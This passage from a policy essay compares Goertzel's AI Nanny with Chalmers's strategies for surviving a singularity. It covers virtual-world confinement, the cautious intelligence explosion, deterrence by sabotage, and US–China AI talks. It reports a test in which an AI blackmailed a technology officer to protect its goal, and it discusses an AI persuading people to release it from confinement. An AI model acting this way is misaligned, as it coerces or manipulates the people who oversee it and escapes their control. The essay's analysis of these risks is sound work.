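In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put less faith in agreements. They argue that armed forces want many of the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. They expect governments to restrain each other by threatening to wreck any project that might give one country control over the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A government might first spy on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training data, attack its cooling systems or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

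This makes Goertzel's first route, in which one party installs the nanny without permission, harder. Other governments would have strong reason to sabotage a machine designed to take control of the world, and the extra years needed to get its goals right would give them more time to do it. Burying the data centres would protect them from some attacks, but could make construction take three to five times as long. The builders could not count on secrecy either, because Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that AI companies could keep their work safe from a superpower's spies. A joint project would give its members less reason to attack, but a country outside it might feel just as threatened.

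Deterrence might slow down a breakaway by a large state, which needs big data centres and has a lot to lose. It is much less useful against terrorists, against whom Hendrycks and colleagues rely on controlling chips and protecting finished models from theft. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, so it could not give people the two centuries Goertzel wanted. Deterrence might still help bring about an agreement, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in.

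### Where did US–China talks stand in late 2026?

By late 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI, but not anything close to a joint project. At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks were specifically about AI++.

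On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times story, also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

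The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the meeting, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

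The two governments had begun to cooperate on the risks but were still competing hard, which gives some support to both Goertzel and Chalmers. The incident channel could be a useful start, since Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and building confidence before moving to a full treaty. A worldwide nanny project would require far more, because each country would have to put some of its best researchers and chips into a machine it did not control, and trust the other not to keep a better one at home.

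## Do Chalmers's own strategies escape his objection?

Two years before he answered Goertzel, Chalmers proposed his own strategies for getting safely through a singularity. They are constraints that developers could put on the AI systems they build, and none involves policing the rest of the world. But a careless rival can overtake a careful developer just as it can overtake a nanny project, so Chalmers's objection may count against his own strategies too.

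### What Chalmers recommended

Chalmers divided the constraints into internal ones, which concern the structure of the AI itself, and external ones, which concern its relation to us.

One kind of internal constraint limits what an AI can do. For example, the AI might answer questions and carry out tasks without having goals of its own. Chalmers thought this could be a useful first step but doubted that it would last, because somebody would eventually build systems with abilities like ours, if only by copying human brains. He therefore concentrated on the AI's values.

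Chalmers thinks humans are the safest source of humanlike values. "Human-based AI" would come from enhancing people's brains or from emulating them, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its owner's behaviour. These systems would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from, including the flaws, but we understand those flaws well. Developers would have to supply the values of any other AI. Chalmers suggested human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and things like peace, justice and scientific progress. He warned that this would take a lot of care, because an AI++ that wanted us to get what we value might do it by changing what we value, and one that valued the same things as us might compete with us for them.

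The main external constraint is to develop AI inside a simulated world and study it there before giving it access to ours. Chalmers concluded that perfect confinement is impossible, or at least pointless, since an AI with no effect on us would be useless. He had almost no hope of confining a superintelligence this way, but thought the simulated world could give people some time to observe early AI and AI+ systems. If those systems seemed helpful, people could remove the barriers in stages.

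A footnote sums up the advice in seven maxims:

1. "Human-based AI first (if possible)." Enhance or emulate human brains before building AI+ in other ways.
2. "Human-friendly AI values (if not)." Give any other kind of AI values that make it good for people.
3. "Initial AIs negatively value the creation of successors." Make the earliest systems strongly averse to building further ones.
4. "Go slow." Allow enough time to keep some control over at least the early stages.
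5. "Create AI in virtual worlds." Test each system in a simulation before it can act in our world.
6. "No red pills." Leave no way out of the simulation from inside, unlike in *The Matrix*, where a red pill provides one.
7. "Minimize input." Let the AI learn as little as possible about us, since it could use that knowledge to talk people into releasing it.

Chalmers also saw four options for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation from the AI systems, inferiority to them, or integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. He favoured integration, through brain enhancement or through uploading, which means moving a mind onto a computer. He admitted that we would probably have to give up our biological brains in the long run. He thought isolation would be like turning our backs on progress, and that inferiority could make our lives much less significant. Inferiority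 might be more attractive if the AI systems cared about our happiness above all, but he still much preferred being their peer.

Life under a nanny would be a comfortable form of inferiority, though Chalmers did not raise this in his reply. A nanny might also block integration for a while, because a person who became more intelligent than the nanny could threaten its work. The block need not be permanent. Chalmers pointed out that people could become superintelligent after AI+ arrived by some other route, perhaps because the AI+ systems wanted to help them.

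### The cautious intelligence explosion

The third and fourth maxims come from a plan that Chalmers called a "cautious intelligence explosion". Developers would make the first AI and AI+ systems place a strong negative value on creating further systems. While those values held, no runaway sequence could start, and people would have time to study the systems and decide whether to continue. If they did, the next generation might start with the same aversion, so that people could study it before anything more intelligent appeared. Chalmers thought this might slow the explosion significantly. He called it "very far from foolproof", but said it might at least make a good outcome more likely.

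Like the cautious explosion, Goertzel's plan uses the motives of an AI+ to delay superintelligence. But in Chalmers's terms, the cautious explosion relies on disinclination and the nanny relies on active prevention, and this difference has large practical consequences.

| | Cautious intelligence explosion | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| What it restrains | Each system's own creation of successors | Everyone's attempts to build a more intelligent AI |
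| Who decides when to proceed | The people studying each generation | The nanny, subject to its 200-year mandate |
| Powers it requires | Control over the developer's own systems | Worldwide surveillance and robots |
| If others do not take part | They carry on as before | The nanny tries to stop them |

Mistakes should be easier to correct in the cautious explosion than with the nanny. If the developers find that an AI+ in a simulation has bad values, they may be able to leave it there and work on a different one. The nanny's builders have to get its goals right before they give it control of the world's robots. But studying one generation is only a partial guide to the next, and Chalmers warned that creating or enhancing a system could always have unforeseen consequences.

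An AI might also override its aversion to creating successors in an emergency. Chalmers imagined a crisis in which an AI could save the world only by creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right. A reckless rival on the verge of success could be such a crisis, so the aversion might fail when it was most needed.

Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. If he was right, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject the values that its predecessors gave it. Chalmers had more sympathy for David Hume's view that a system can have any values, however intelligent it is. If Kant was right, the cautious explosion would be more exposed to this change in values than the nanny, because it would produce a series of ever more intelligent systems, while the nanny's intelligence would change only slowly. But Kant also thought that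 a fully rational being would be fully moral, in which case the change might be for the better.

### Could a careless developer get there first?

Chalmers saw this problem in 2010. He wrote that some of his constraints could slow the path to AI or AI+, and that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore them. He said it was "far from clear" that we would be in a position to impose the constraints. He thought the practical side of imposing them deserved attention, but he largely set it aside and asked which constraints would be beneficial in principle.

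The overtaking objection applies readily to Chalmers's own strategies. A careful AI+ at level n takes longer to build than a careless one, so a careless rival may reach level n + 1 before the careful developer has finished. The extra work should be less than for a nanny, which must also be fit to police the world. But the nanny's builders do the extra work once, before they switch it on, while a cautious intelligence explosion adds a delay at every generation.

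Suppose a careful developer starts with a lead of L years and pauses for r years to study each generation, while its rival builds at the same speed without pausing. The careful developer loses r years of its lead per level, so the rival draws level after

L / r

generations. With a three-year lead and one-year pauses, that is three generations, no matter how fast AI advances. The date does depend on the speed. If each generation takes two years to build, the rival catches up nine years after the careful developer reached its starting level. If each takes six months, the rival needs only four and a half years. To keep its lead, the careful developer would have to shorten its pauses or persuade the rival to pause too.

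The maxim to build human-based AI first is especially vulnerable to his objection. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well, another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligence, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He meant these as rough and conservative estimates, but other kinds of AI could clearly arrive much sooner. He had already conceded in 2010 that they might come first, and that it was "probably unrealistic" to deter people from working on them, which is very close to his later objection to the nanny.

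Developers have since gone against several of the other maxims. In a conversation with the journalist Chris Hayes for the MS NOW podcast episode *The AI End Game* (2026), transcribed by ry (2026) as *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, Chalmers remarked that language models learn by imitating human text and that AI agents can now perform all kinds of actions on the internet. These practices are nearly the opposite of minimizing input and keeping AI in a virtual world.

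The aversion to creating successors has fared no better. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, reports that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. These companies are trying to build systems that are good at creating successors. The statement also warns that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the work. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were describing pressure on their own employers, so their statement is better evidence for Chalmers's worry about competition than anything he had in 2010.

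Friendly values have done better, probably because customers want them. Chalmers told Hayes that developers use human feedback to train their systems to be helpful, harmless and honest. But a system can learn to produce harmless answers without caring about people. Hayes brought up "emergent misalignment", in which training for one purpose leads to bad behaviour that nobody rewarded. Chalmers replied by describing a test scenario in which an AI blackmailed a technology officer to protect its original goal.

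Goertzel's nanny addresses the question that Chalmers set aside, because it would impose restraint on developers who don't want it. The need for this is clearest in Chalmers's own example of a "singularity bomb", which he described in a footnote as an AI+ designed mainly to destroy the planet and, until it succeeds, to create ever more intelligent systems with the same aim. Anyone who wanted to build one wouldn't follow his maxims, so somebody would have to stop them. If a nanny can't be ready in time, people would have to do it through something like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

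### Why the maxims might still help

An AI Nanny protects no one until it is finished, and even then it fails if it can't control its rivals. Chalmers's maxims, by contrast, can do some good without anyone else's agreement. A developer who follows them makes its own AI safer, and if that developer is leading, the most intelligent AI in the world is safer. A developer can also follow only some of the maxims. For example, giving an AI friendly values would be worthwhile even if nobody kept it in a virtual world.

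Two other replies Chalmers wrote in 2012 support this way of thinking. The economist Robin Hanson had compared conflicts between humans and machines to those between generations, and suggested contracts in which the older generation pays the younger one to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers answered that AI+ systems would be so much more powerful than us that we might have too little to offer them, and they might have little incentive to respect our laws. He mentioned how invading societies have treated indigenous ones. Even on Hanson's approach, whether the contracts worked would depend greatly on what the AI systems valued.

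The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought that people should never release an AI from confinement, even with reason to believe it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought it was probably inevitable that someone would produce an unconfined AI+, and it would presumably be better if the first one was benign. Like the overtaking objection, this assumes that one group's restraint will not stop everyone else. But here the assumption gives careful developers a reason to produce one first, which is hard to reconcile with "Go slow".

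A benign AI+ may also not be enough. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that we can expect disaster if there is ever a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values. If so, a benign AI+ that merely behaved well would not protect us from a malign one that came later. It would have to stop people from building the malign one, or at least contain it, which is much of what Goertzel's AI Nanny would do. It might need less power than Goertzel wanted, but its developers would still have to decide how much to give it.

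The maxims could even do harm if only some developers follow them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers are equally likely to finish first, and that the chance of disaster is 30% if the careful one does and 50% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 40%. If the maxims cut the risk from the careful developer to 10% without slowing it down, the overall risk falls to 30%. But if they also reduce its chance of finishing first to one in five, the overall risk rises to 42%. With these numbers, the maxims lower the overall risk only if the careful developer keeps more than a one in four chance of finishing first.

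That condition is much easier to meet than a nanny project's, which is to stay ahead of everyone. A careful developer could also monitor its lead and drop the maxims that slow it down most. The maxims that cause the least delay are therefore the most likely to survive competition, whether or not they matter most.

Chalmers has become more worried since he wrote the maxims. In 2010 he declined to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In his 2026 conversation with Hayes, according to ry's transcript, he said AI had advanced much faster than he expected. He called the risks "enormous" and found it very difficult to be optimistic on balance. He said it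 would be very important, but very difficult, to have some kind of control over systems more intelligent than us. He did not say who should exercise that control or how. If he is right about the risks, leaving each developer to choose its own constraints looks less adequate than it did in 2010.
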